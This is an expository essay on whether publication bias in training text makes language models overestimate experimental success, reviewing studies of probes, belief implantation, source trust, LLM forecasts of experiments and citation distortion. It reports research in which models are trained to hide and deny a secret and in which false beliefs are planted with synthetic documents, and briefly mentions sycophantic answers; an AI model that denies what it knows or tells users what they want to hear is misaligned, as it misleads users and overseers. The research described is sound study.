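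There is good evidence that a model's internal representations can be more accurate than its answers. Much of it comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that detect information in a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which probes recovered the right answers from models that gave wrong ones. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to act on a piece of information, such as the user being a woman, and to deny having it when asked. The most effective way to extract the secret was to change what the model was conditioned on, by writing the opening of its reply and letting it continue.

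Researchers deliberately planted those secrets and wrong answers, so the experiments show that the gap is possible, not that ordinary training on journals produces it. The size of the gap also varies from fact to fact. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained separate versions of a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each to assert one falsehood. Every version did so, but some still represented the truth strongly and others had largely lost it.

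In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) propose three tests for whether a model believes a claim. The model should use the claim in tasks where it matters indirectly, defend it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted false claims, such as that people bake cakes at 450°F, in a 70-billion-parameter model, either by stating the claim in a prompt or by training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if it were true. The prompted versions used the claim in practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The trained versions usually kept it, even after being told that their training had included something false.

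Plausibility made a large difference. Models' belief in claims that contradict basic science was fragile, while their belief in subtle technical falsehoods mostly persisted. This suggests that a model may not see through a biased literature, because an antidepressant effect that is a third too large is entirely plausible. Slocum and colleagues also found that a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In the same way, a model might explain publication bias correctly and then draw up a research budget that assumes nine in ten trials succeed.

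Internal readings and behaviour sometimes agree. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares a model with further-trained versions of it on 80 facts. The original model's internal activity strongly marked the false ones as false, and it still held to them after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations. The further-trained versions, whose activity showed little sign of falsity, held to them in 47% to 55%. Such a reading would be useful for published claims too, but checking it requires facts whose truth researchers already know, and they usually don't know whether an effect that rests on a filtered literature is real.

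### Learning which sources to trust

A model might correct for a biased corpus by learning which documents to believe. Perhaps training favours true statements even without labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every error his generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%.

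When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Larger models, with up to three billion parameters, also lost their preference for the truth when they could predict which wrong answer would appear. A publication filter is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, since it pushes nearly every estimate in the same direction. The analogy is loose, though, because one of Krestnikov's single-rule conditions left a mild, unexplained preference for the truth.

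Labels on documents can help a predictor hold accurate beliefs. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions stating who each alias referred to. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

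In a second round of training, the model was trained only on new definitions, with nothing to check them against. It still learned more from those with the reliable tag, and gave better answers about the people they described. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how much to learn from each source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as the model inferring each source's reliability from its earlier training data.

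The effect, measured entirely on artificial data, was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. However, when asked directly who an alias was, models answered more accurately from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

In one variation that is especially relevant to journals, the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, and the model absorbed the false definitions with that tag more than the true definitions with the unreliable tag. The model could learn reliability only from agreement with other text. If textbooks and reviews repeat what journals print, the journals will look reliable whether or not their claims are true.

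Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group truthful writers together by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They trained an assistant called Alpaca on true answers to questions that attract popular misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so better question-answering in general can't explain the rise. The training seems to have changed which kind of writer the model imitates.

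Joshi and colleagues then trained tiny models on arithmetic written by invented authors, each with a name and some correct or incorrect ideas about what the symbols meant. When some authors were consistently truthful, the model extended their truthfulness to symbols it had never seen them use. This generalization failed when each author was right about different symbols, so that no group was generally truthful. In the models trained with a truthful group, probes found both the true and the false answer, whichever author the model was imitating. This fits the idea that a model computes several answers and selects the one the writer would give.

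Judging the reliability of sources does not help much with publication bias. The 50 true positive and 45 false positive papers in the invented field could come from the same laboratories, appear in the same journals and be written in the same style. The distortion comes from missing papers, and judging how trustworthy the published ones are cannot correct for it. Source reliability is more useful against spin and p-hacking, which leave signs in the text.

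More recent work gives further reason for doubt. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on documents that reported invented events, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document opened and closed with warnings that the story was false. Training still raised the share of answers that treated the claims as true from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% for documents without warnings. When the documents were placed in the prompt instead, the share was only 15.3%. In a smaller model, labelling a claim as fiction or giving it a 3% probability of being true did not help either.

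The wording made a big difference. Corrections that named the real winner brought the figure down to 39.9%. When the denial was part of the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win"), the figure fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. By analogy, a sentence saying that a drug failed to beat the placebo may do more to make a model's beliefs accurate than a general warning that the literature on the drug is biased. Mayne and colleagues think their results are evidence against language models learning strong models of source reliability, or at least ones that generalise widely.

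Mayne and colleagues' finding may not extend to ordinary training, which must teach models something about which texts to believe, since they know that Harry Potter is fictional. Mayne and colleagues trained on a narrow set of documents after the main training, and a broad corpus may work differently. They suggest that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn what the warnings mean, though a small attempt to teach this gave mixed or negative results. In a discussion of the paper, they also described rough early tests with retracted scientific articles. In some cases a model repeated a retracted article's conclusion when asked about the subject, but correctly said that the article had been retracted when asked about the article itself. This is only suggestive, because training on copies without the retraction notice could also explain it.

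Models are also poor judges of sources in a prompt. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers changed more with a source's popularity (a correlation of 0.07) than with its reliability (0.03). The correlation with the models' own estimates of reliability was 0.46, so much of the problem was that those estimates were wrong. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models clearly preferred sources with a reputation for credibility, although their stated preferences often differed from their behavior. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a description of sound methods with statistics made the least influential source dominant, and impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. All three papers study text in the prompt, and a model might weigh sources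 differently while training on them.

Developers could make it easier for a model to learn about its sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web address to the start of its text during training. Scrambled addresses worked about as well, which suggests that the labels help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source. Such labels would let a model learn that one journal's claims fail to replicate more often than another's, if the corpus contains enough replication studies to show it.

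### Results that left no trace

A predictor cannot learn about events that had no effect on its training text. The filtered field has 896 unpublished null results. A model could in principle infer from the cliff in the p-values and a few replications that null results are missing, and estimate their ratio to the positive ones. It could not count them, because the filter can be recovered only up to scale, and it could not list them. If asked whether a particular compound has already failed in another laboratory, the model could at best give a probability.

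The absence of a paper can be evidence of a null result. In the TESS archive, 22% of all experiments had null results, compared with about 69% of those that nobody wrote up. If a model's training text included a record of an experiment, such as a registry entry, a grant announcement or a line on someone's CV, but no paper on it, the model could reasonably assign a higher probability to a null result. It could not make this inference about an experiment that left no record, such as one that a student ran and mentioned only to a supervisor.

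## What models' predictions of experiments show

A model that has learned the publication bias in its training text should overestimate how often experiments succeed and how large their effects are. Researchers can test this by describing an experiment to a model, asking it to predict the result, and comparing the prediction with the actual result.

To test whether publication bias makes a model overestimate how often experiments succeed, researchers need experiments whose outcomes are absent from the training corpus, since the model could otherwise recall the results. The set also needs a known success rate and must include unpublished experiments. If all the test cases came from journals, a model that predicted nine successes in ten would look accurate, because the test cases would have passed through the same filter as the corpus. Post-training might also make an assistant too optimistic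 about every field, so researchers need to check whether the overestimate is larger in fields with more publication bias.

A simple equation separates the two kinds of optimism. For each field,

average forecast − true success rate = α + β × (published success rate − true success rate).

Here α is the model's general optimism, and β is the share of a field's publication bias that reaches the model's forecasts. A model with β = 1 and α = 0 expects experiments to succeed as often as journals report. In the older antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied, the published success rate was 43 points above the true one. In the TESS survey experiments, the gap was 13 points, counting mixed results as successes. A model with β = 1 would therefore overestimate success much more for the drug trials. A model that overestimated both by 30 points would be too optimistic for some reason other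 than publication bias. Two fields aren't enough to estimate β, though, because they differ in many ways besides publication bias.

Chauhan also measures a field's bias by its null result gap, which is the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36% from a published success rate of 92% to get 0.56. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. In the invented field with 1,000 hypotheses, the gap is about 0.43, and it would be close to zero if journals published everything. Chauhan doesn't test whether any model's errors follow these gaps, and three fields chosen for their well-documented replication problems would be too few to show that they do.

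### Simulated survey experiments

The closest thing to a clean test appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and about 119,000 American participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. In a typical survey experiment, one group reads a message, another reads something else or nothing, and both answer the same questions.

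According to Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, the team gave GPT-4 profiles of hypothetical respondents, along with the messages and questions, and asked how those people would answer. The predicted effect is the difference between the average simulated answers in two groups.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall can't explain it. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with slightly different data, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. But the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

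Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still greatly overestimate them. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 was good at predicting which message would work better but bad at estimating how much difference it would make.

The team also tested predictions against 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

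For the unpublished studies, this design meets the condition on training data. It also compares the predictions with effects that journals had not yet selected. A model could have learned to exaggerate effects by roughly a factor of two from journals. In SCORE, the median published effect was 2.5 times the median in the replications, whereas journals exaggerated the benefit of antidepressants by only about a third. If GPT-4 learned to exaggerate from journals, it should exaggerate effects more in psychology experiments than in drug trials, but a single average across survey experiments can't show whether it does.

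*KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that people overestimated the effects too. This would fit the idea that the literature misleads both people and models if those forecasters had spent years reading psychology journals. But if they had never read one, they must have had some other reason to think that a short message changes many minds. A model could learn that mistake from ordinary web pages, where people write as if arguments were more persuasive than they are.

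Researchers who use these exaggerated predictions to plan studies may recruit too few participants. Suppose a researcher recruits enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect that a model predicts. If the real effect is half that size, the chance is only about 29%. When the result is statistically significant, the estimated effect is on average about 1.85 times the true effect because of the winner's curse, which is close to the model's prediction of twice the true effect. If a journal published only the significant results, they would appear to confirm the model's predictions.

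Researchers could correct for the exaggeration by halving every prediction, if the factor is the same for all experiments. But they can only learn the factor from real experiments, and it may differ for another kind of study. Combining GPT-4's predictions with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

### Simulated effects and published effects

Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, the simulations recovered 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, cite two versions of the work and give ranges of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. They add that the simulated participants often produced larger effects than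 real people did, and significant results where the original studies had found none.

These were published experiments that GPT-4 may have read about, so the test doesn't meet two of the conditions for a clean test. But the inflated effects are still informative because the simulations were compared with published results. If journals exaggerated effects by a factor of two, a model that had learned its expectations from journals would also double them, and its simulations would match the published results on average. Cui and colleagues often found larger effects than the published ones, so the bias in journals can't be the only cause. It could still contribute if the model also learned from press releases and popular books that exaggerate more than the papers do.

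Reported accuracy can be misleading for a similar reason. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a language model predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. In Fanelli's sample, 84% of papers reported a positive result. On a set of experiments with the same share of positive results, a program that always answered "the treatment worked" would be right 84% of the time.

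### Other reasons why simulated effects are too large

Simulated people's answers may vary less than real people's. When answers vary less, the same difference between groups gives a larger effect size and a smaller p-value. Suppose a message raises support by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and each group has 100 people. If their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size is 0.1 and the result is not significant (p = 0.48). If the standard deviation is only 5, the same 2 points give an effect size of 0.4 and a p-value of 0.005. A model could therefore predict the average change perfectly and still give a significant result where the real experiment found a null one.

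There is some evidence that simulated subjects give less varied answers than real people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) describe GPT-3.5 this way in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, and Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* lists the problem among the known weaknesses of simulated subjects. Researchers sometimes make it worse by setting the model to give its most probable answer every time, so that two simulated people with identical profiles always agree.

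Hoq and Weninger used that setting to simulate an experiment on political headlines. In the real experiment, 522 people rated how accurate the headlines were, and some of them also saw a label with an AI system's verdict. After allowing for political affiliation, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. In the simulated ratings, it accounted for 0.2% with GPT-5.2, 0.1% with Gemma 2, and 16.8% with Llama 3.2, a much smaller model. Llama's result is hard to attribute to publication bias, since the other models probably learned from many of the same articles and did not exaggerate the effect. This was only one experiment, though, and too little spread in the simulated ratings would inflate the label's share of the variation.

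Too little spread can't explain errors in the raw difference between groups. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured this difference using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Three small models received each participant's profile, including age, politics and household appliances, and predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and performance on a task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted all three outcomes to a scale from 0 to 100.

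The models' answers for individual people were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as good as simple regressions fitted to the survey data, which were off by 23 or 24. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, and the regressions' by about 4. Across countries, the accuracy of the models' individual answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their estimated effects (correlation 0.10).

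Trying to make the simulated people more realistic sometimes made the effect estimates less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models the answers of six similar people, the individual answers improved but the effect estimates got worse in eight of nine cases. A team that checked only whether its simulated answers looked real would have chosen the prompt that included those six people's answers. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8 points to 44.

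These figures count overestimates and underestimates alike, so they don't show that the models' predicted effects were too large. The models overestimated how much some messages changed people's attitudes, but GPT-4o-mini underestimated how much an exercise about one's future self affected tree planting.

Li and Ji suggest that the models infer people's actions from their beliefs. The correlation between climate belief and tree planting was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those that GPT-4o-mini simulated. It rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to beliefs to actions. A model that does this would predict that a persuasive message changes behaviour too, even if its training text contained no biased journals. But the prompt that produced the correlation of 0.75 also gave the most accurate effect estimates, so this inference can't account for most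 of the error.

A model may also infer the purpose of an experiment and respond in the way the hypothesis predicts. Psychologists have long worried about human participants doing this, and a model trained on thousands of psychology papers should be able to do it easily. For example, if the prompt contains a passage about the scientific consensus on climate change and then asks about belief in climate change, the hypothesis is obvious.

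Li and Ji's tests with rewritten messages give indirect evidence on whether models predict results by guessing the researchers' hypothesis. When the argument of the consensus message was reversed, GPT-4o-mini overestimated the message's effect on belief by about 4.5 points less, so its prediction depended partly on what the message said. But a reversed message also suggests a reversed hypothesis, so a model that was guessing the hypothesis would change its prediction too. Experiments whose results surprised the researchers would be a better test, because a model that was guessing the hypothesis would predict the effect they had hoped for.

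Playing along may come from post-training. Stanford HAI's article also mentions sycophantic answers, which tell users what they seem to want to hear. Human raters may have rewarded these answers. Researchers could check by running the same simulation with a raw text predictor and with the assistant made from it. If only the assistant inflated the effects, the cause would be post-training, since both have the same training corpus.

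### Predictions in the natural sciences

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers took the experiments from papers that appeared after March 2025, to avoid results that were already in the models' training data. Specialists described the set-up and measurements of each experiment, and the models had to choose from a list of outcomes, give a number, or describe the result in words. The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts got about 20%.

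The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Background information selected by experts improved the models' accuracy by about 3 points, but background the models wrote themselves often reduced it.

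*SciPredict* was designed to measure accuracy, and it can't show whether models have inherited publication bias. All its outcomes come from papers, so it has no record of similar experiments that failed. Many of the errors, such as picking the wrong temperature for growing a crystal, are also neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Sehwag and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

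Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested models on hypotheses with a known base rate, and their result goes against the idea that models simply inherit the bias in their training text. They built 96,000 hypotheses from large biological datasets. Each hypothesis was that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a certain line of cancer cells, that the cells need a certain gene to thrive, or that a genetic variant is linked to a trait. Exactly half of each kind had direct experimental support. A model read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the hypothesis was one of the supported ones.

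They scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − θ)²,

where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis had support and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because half of the hypotheses had support, a forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they would rank the supported one higher about three times out of four. But the probabilities they gave were too low overall. If they had simply absorbed the success rate of published papers, those probabilities should have been too high.

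The low probabilities may even reflect an accurate estimate of how often drugs affect genes. Most drugs probably have no effect on most genes, so far fewer than half of all such hypotheses would be true if researchers didn't balance the set. Suppose the real share is 10%. A model using that base rate should assign a hypothesis a 50% probability when the evidence is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. In a set where half of the hypotheses are true, the same evidence should lead to 90%. The model would look far too cautious, although it had made no mistake about biology. Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, which modestly improved their probabilities but made the models worse at ranking hypotheses.

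Laboratory screens of this kind are also a poor place to look for publication bias. A screen records a result for every gene it measures, including the many that don't respond, so a model is less likely to pick up a bias from missing results. The datasets are also public, so a model might have seen some of the results in training.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3, on 32,000 of these hypotheses from each field. Its average forecast moved close to 50%, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. A short period of extra training changed the probabilities a great deal, even though the original training corpus was the same. It is therefore risky to use a model's probabilities after post-training to infer what it learned from journals.

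The experiment also measured how much the models revised their predictions after each new result. All of them tended to revise them too much. When untrained Qwen3 answered without reasoning first, its revisions were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified, measured in log odds. A model like this could start with sensible predictions about a drug and still become far too confident after reading three published successes.

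### Forecasts of replication

Predicting whether a published claim will replicate is a slightly different test, because the original study is already known to have succeeded. The model has to estimate how strongly that success supports the claim. In the invented field, the relevant figure is 53%, not the 10% for an untested hypothesis.

The New York Times (2026) reports that the SCORE programme began partly because Adam Russell, then at DARPA, wondered whether artificial intelligence could judge how trustworthy a study was. Scientists first needed far more data on replication, which SCORE began collecting in 2019. The programme eventually involved 865 researchers.

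In SCORE, two groups of human forecasts about whether claims would replicate were right 76% and 78% of the time, while three machine systems were not consistently effective. Only about half of the claims replicated, so someone who expected every claim to hold up would have been right about half the time. Newer AI systems appear to be much more accurate than the three in SCORE.

A forecaster can be highly accurate and still be biased towards predicting success. Suppose 49 of 100 claims replicate. One forecaster expects 72 to replicate, including all 49 that do, and another expects only 26, all of which do. Both are right about 77 claims, but the first forecaster's mistakes are all too optimistic, while the second's are all too pessimistic.

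The Brier score has the same limitation, because squaring removes the direction of the error. If half of the claims in a set replicate, forecasting 70% for every claim and forecasting 30% for every claim both score 0.29. The score does penalise extreme optimism. If 49% of claims replicate, a model that gave each one a 91% chance, the share of positive papers in the invented field, would score about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Researchers can check whether a model overestimates how often published claims replicate by comparing its average forecast with the share that replicated, both overall and within each field.

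Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions directly, without simulating participants. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), they report that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Again, these correlations don't show whether the forecasts were too large. Comparing the sizes of direct forecasts and simulated effects could help to separate the rival explanations. If a model exaggerated just as much in its direct forecasts, a lack of variety among simulated people couldn't be the cause.

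### A test with clinical trials

Clinical trials are well suited to testing for inheritance, because registries list many trials before anyone knows the results. Lee proposes using the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov for such a test, in which models would forecast the results of completed trials from their starting details.

The proposed measures would need some changes to detect a general overestimate. Lee's main one, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failed one, so it would stay the same if the model added 20 points to every probability. Lee would also look at the probabilities that models gave to failed trials, but even an unbiased forecaster who knew only that half of all trials succeed would give each of those failures a 50% chance. Comparing the average forecast for all trials with the share that succeeded would test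 for an overestimate directly.

The test should also use trials whose results appeared after the model's training ended, because the model may already have been trained on the results of older ones. It should include trials that were stopped early, since companies stop some because the drug isn't working, and leaving those out would introduce survivorship bias. The test also needs to define "success", because a drug can succeed in several trials and still not be approved. Lee notes that over 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, but individual trials succeed more often than that suggests. A model that used the approval rate to predict trial results would underestimate how often trials succeed.

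Lee's second proposed experiment would supply records of earlier trials along with the question. One group of prompts would contain only related successes, another only failures, another both, and another both with an explanation of why each failure happened. Lee expects successes alone to make forecasts worse than no records would, and the mixture to work better than failures alone. The number of failure records would range from 10 to 200, to show how much each addition helps.

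Some support for this comes from chemistry, where Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues that improved a language model's predictions of reactions by training it on failed ones. The most useful prompts would be those that contain only successes, because they resemble what a model sees when it searches the published literature. A model that had learned about publication bias should discount these successes. If its predictions became more optimistic with each success, even after it was told that someone had removed the failures, it would be making the same mistake as a reader who assumes that journals publish a representative sample of results. Running the same prompts on the model before and after post-training would then show which stage of training had produced the mistake.

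## How repeated claims gain weight in training

A model's predictions about a treatment may also depend on how often each result appears in its training text. Suppose one trial finds that zelotrine, the invented antidepressant, relieves depression. The university issues a press release, and 40 news sites reprint it almost word for word. Over the next ten years, other researchers mention the trial in the introductions to their papers, and it appears in reviews, textbooks and an encyclopedia. Suppose there are 200 of these derivative texts, which pass on a study's result without adding any data. Meanwhile, three other teams repeat the trial and find no benefit. Each publishes one article, which nobody else writes about.

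The corpus now contains 201 texts in which zelotrine works and three in which it doesn't, although only one of the four independent studies found a benefit. Training adds up the model's error over every document, so each text counts separately. If every text contains the words "zelotrine is" followed by either "effective" or "ineffective", and the model gives "effective" a probability of p, its total error on that word is

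−201 log p − 3 log(1 − p).

This is smallest when p is 201/204, or 98.5%.

A predictor that kept track of where each text came from would draw a different conclusion about the drug. In the invented field with 1,000 hypotheses, one positive study raises the chance that a claim is true from 10% to 53%. Each failed replication then roughly halves the odds, because a null result has a probability of 50% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. After three failures the odds are

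1/9 × 10 × (0.50/0.95)³ ≈ 0.16,

which is a probability of about 14%. The 200 derivative texts hardly change this figure. A journalist who rewrites a press release would write the same article whether or not the drug worked, so the article adds nothing for a reader who already knows about the trial. A predictor that mistook all 201 texts for separate successful trials would be virtually certain that zelotrine works.

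Both predictors would continue a random text about the drug the same way but would differ on the registry entry for a fifth trial. The predictor that tracked sources would give that trial about an 11% chance of success.

Scientific papers often don't show where their claims came from. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a study from an intermediary paper but cite only the original. Their papers appear to be based on independent readings of the study, even when they repeat the intermediary's mistakes.

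### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

The zelotrine example resembles the real case of beta amyloid, a protein that supposedly accumulates in the muscle fibres of patients with a wasting disease. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces how that claim spread. The four heavily cited studies that supported it all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the six neglected studies came from independent laboratories. Together, these three examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres.

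Most of the growth came from papers without any data on the question. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, and the paths they formed grew 777-fold to 220,553. Critical citations reached only 21, forming 28 paths. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all the paths. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical studies, and most authors didn't mention them. The laboratory behind the supportive studies had also produced two of the critical ones, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than rival scientists.

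Some authors changed a result when they cited it. In one study, three of five patients had none of the protein and the other two had it in a few fibres, yet three later papers cited the study as support for the claim. Another early paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating flatly that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations given for this claim about timing, nine were to papers that didn't discuss timing. A text predictor trained on such papers would often get the confident version without the original "may".

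Greenberg didn't test whether the protein accumulates. He studied only one claim, so his results don't show how common such distortions are. He also simulated a literature in which every author who made the claim acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected studies became authorities in the network, alongside the supportive ones.

### How many negative results does science need to publish?

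Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of how claims become accepted. Researchers test a claim again and again, and readers revise their belief in it after each published result. If belief rises above an upper threshold, the claim becomes an accepted fact. If it falls below a lower one, readers reject the claim. The main parameters are:

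| Parameter | Meaning | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| α | Chance that a test of a false claim is positive | 5% to 25% |
| β | Chance that a test of a true claim is negative | 20% or 40% |
| ρ₀ | Chance of publishing a negative result, relative to a positive one | 0 to 1 |
| q₀ | Readers' initial belief in the claim | 50% |
| τ₀, τ₁ | Thresholds for rejection and acceptance | 10% and 90%, or 0.1% and 99.9% |

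Readers use Bayes' rule but don't allow for publication bias. Each positive paper multiplies their odds by (1 − β)/α, and each negative paper multiplies them by β/(1 − α). If the claim is false, the share of published tests that are positive is

α / [α + (1 − α)ρ₀].

If tests have a 5% false positive rate and a 40% false negative rate, a positive paper multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 12, while a negative one divides them by only about 2.4. Readers therefore need nearly three negative papers to cancel one positive paper, and their confidence in a false claim rises on average whenever more than about 26% of its published tests are positive. If journals publish negative results 10% as readily as positive ones, 34% of the published tests of a false claim are positive, and readers move towards accepting it. At 40%, the share of positive tests falls to 12% and readers move towards rejecting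 the claim. With strict thresholds for accepting or rejecting a claim, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to become accepted unless journals published negative results at least 20% as readily as positive ones. True claims nearly always became accepted, whatever the publication bias.

When ρ₀, the fraction of negative results that get published, is very low, asking for more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help, because each new paper pushes belief in the wrong direction on average.

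Journals published null results from the TESS survey experiments about a third as often as strong ones, which is above the 20% level. But p-hacking raises the level needed. If 25% of tests of a false claim come out positive while readers still assume 5%, and tests miss a true claim 20% of the time, the model implies that journals would have to publish negative results about 59% as readily as positive ones to stop belief in the false claim from drifting upwards. Nissen and colleagues found that in this case some false claims could become accepted even if journals published every result.

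Every paper in this model reports a real test. Derivative texts would further mislead readers who mistook them for evidence. With α at 5% and β at 40%, a false claim would gain credibility with these readers even without publication bias if each positive paper had six derivative texts and the negative papers had none.

### How models respond to repetition

Models recall a fact better when more of their training documents contain it. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small language models trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. They searched the collection for the answers to thousands of quiz questions, then used another model to discard documents that contained the right words by coincidence. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The smallest models, with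 about 560 million parameters, answered almost nothing correctly and showed no such trend. When Gu and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, frequency still mattered, but less.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining (2025)* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, another model with public training data, recalled it correctly. The logarithm implies diminishing returns, so going from one mention to ten helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred.

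Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern for scholarly references. They asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics and used software to check whether the works existed and the details were right. For 16 of the models, the quality of the references roughly followed

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic went with a rise of about 0.08 in the score, while a tenfold increase in model size within a family usually went with a rise of about 0.22 to 0.24.

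If claims behave as topics do, a large model may retain both the zelotrine trial and its three failed replications, because going from three texts to 201 is less than two tenfold steps. These studies don't test which result the model would present as true.

They are also observational, and facts that people write about often may be easier to learn for other reasons. Experiments that vary the number of exposures are better evidence that repetition itself matters. Smith and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who related the memorisation of facts to model size and the number of passes over the training data. Slocum and colleagues' experiments show that training on many versions of a false claim can make a model believe it, but they used 40,000 synthetic documents, 200 times as many as in the zelotrine example.

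### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Developers remove exact duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each document and deleting any document whose fingerprint has already appeared. To remove near-duplicates, they typically compare the short word sequences in two documents and delete one if the overlap is large. This would remove the 40 reprints of the zelotrine press release but keep the original, reducing the count in the drug's favor from 201 to 161 and leaving the count against it at three.

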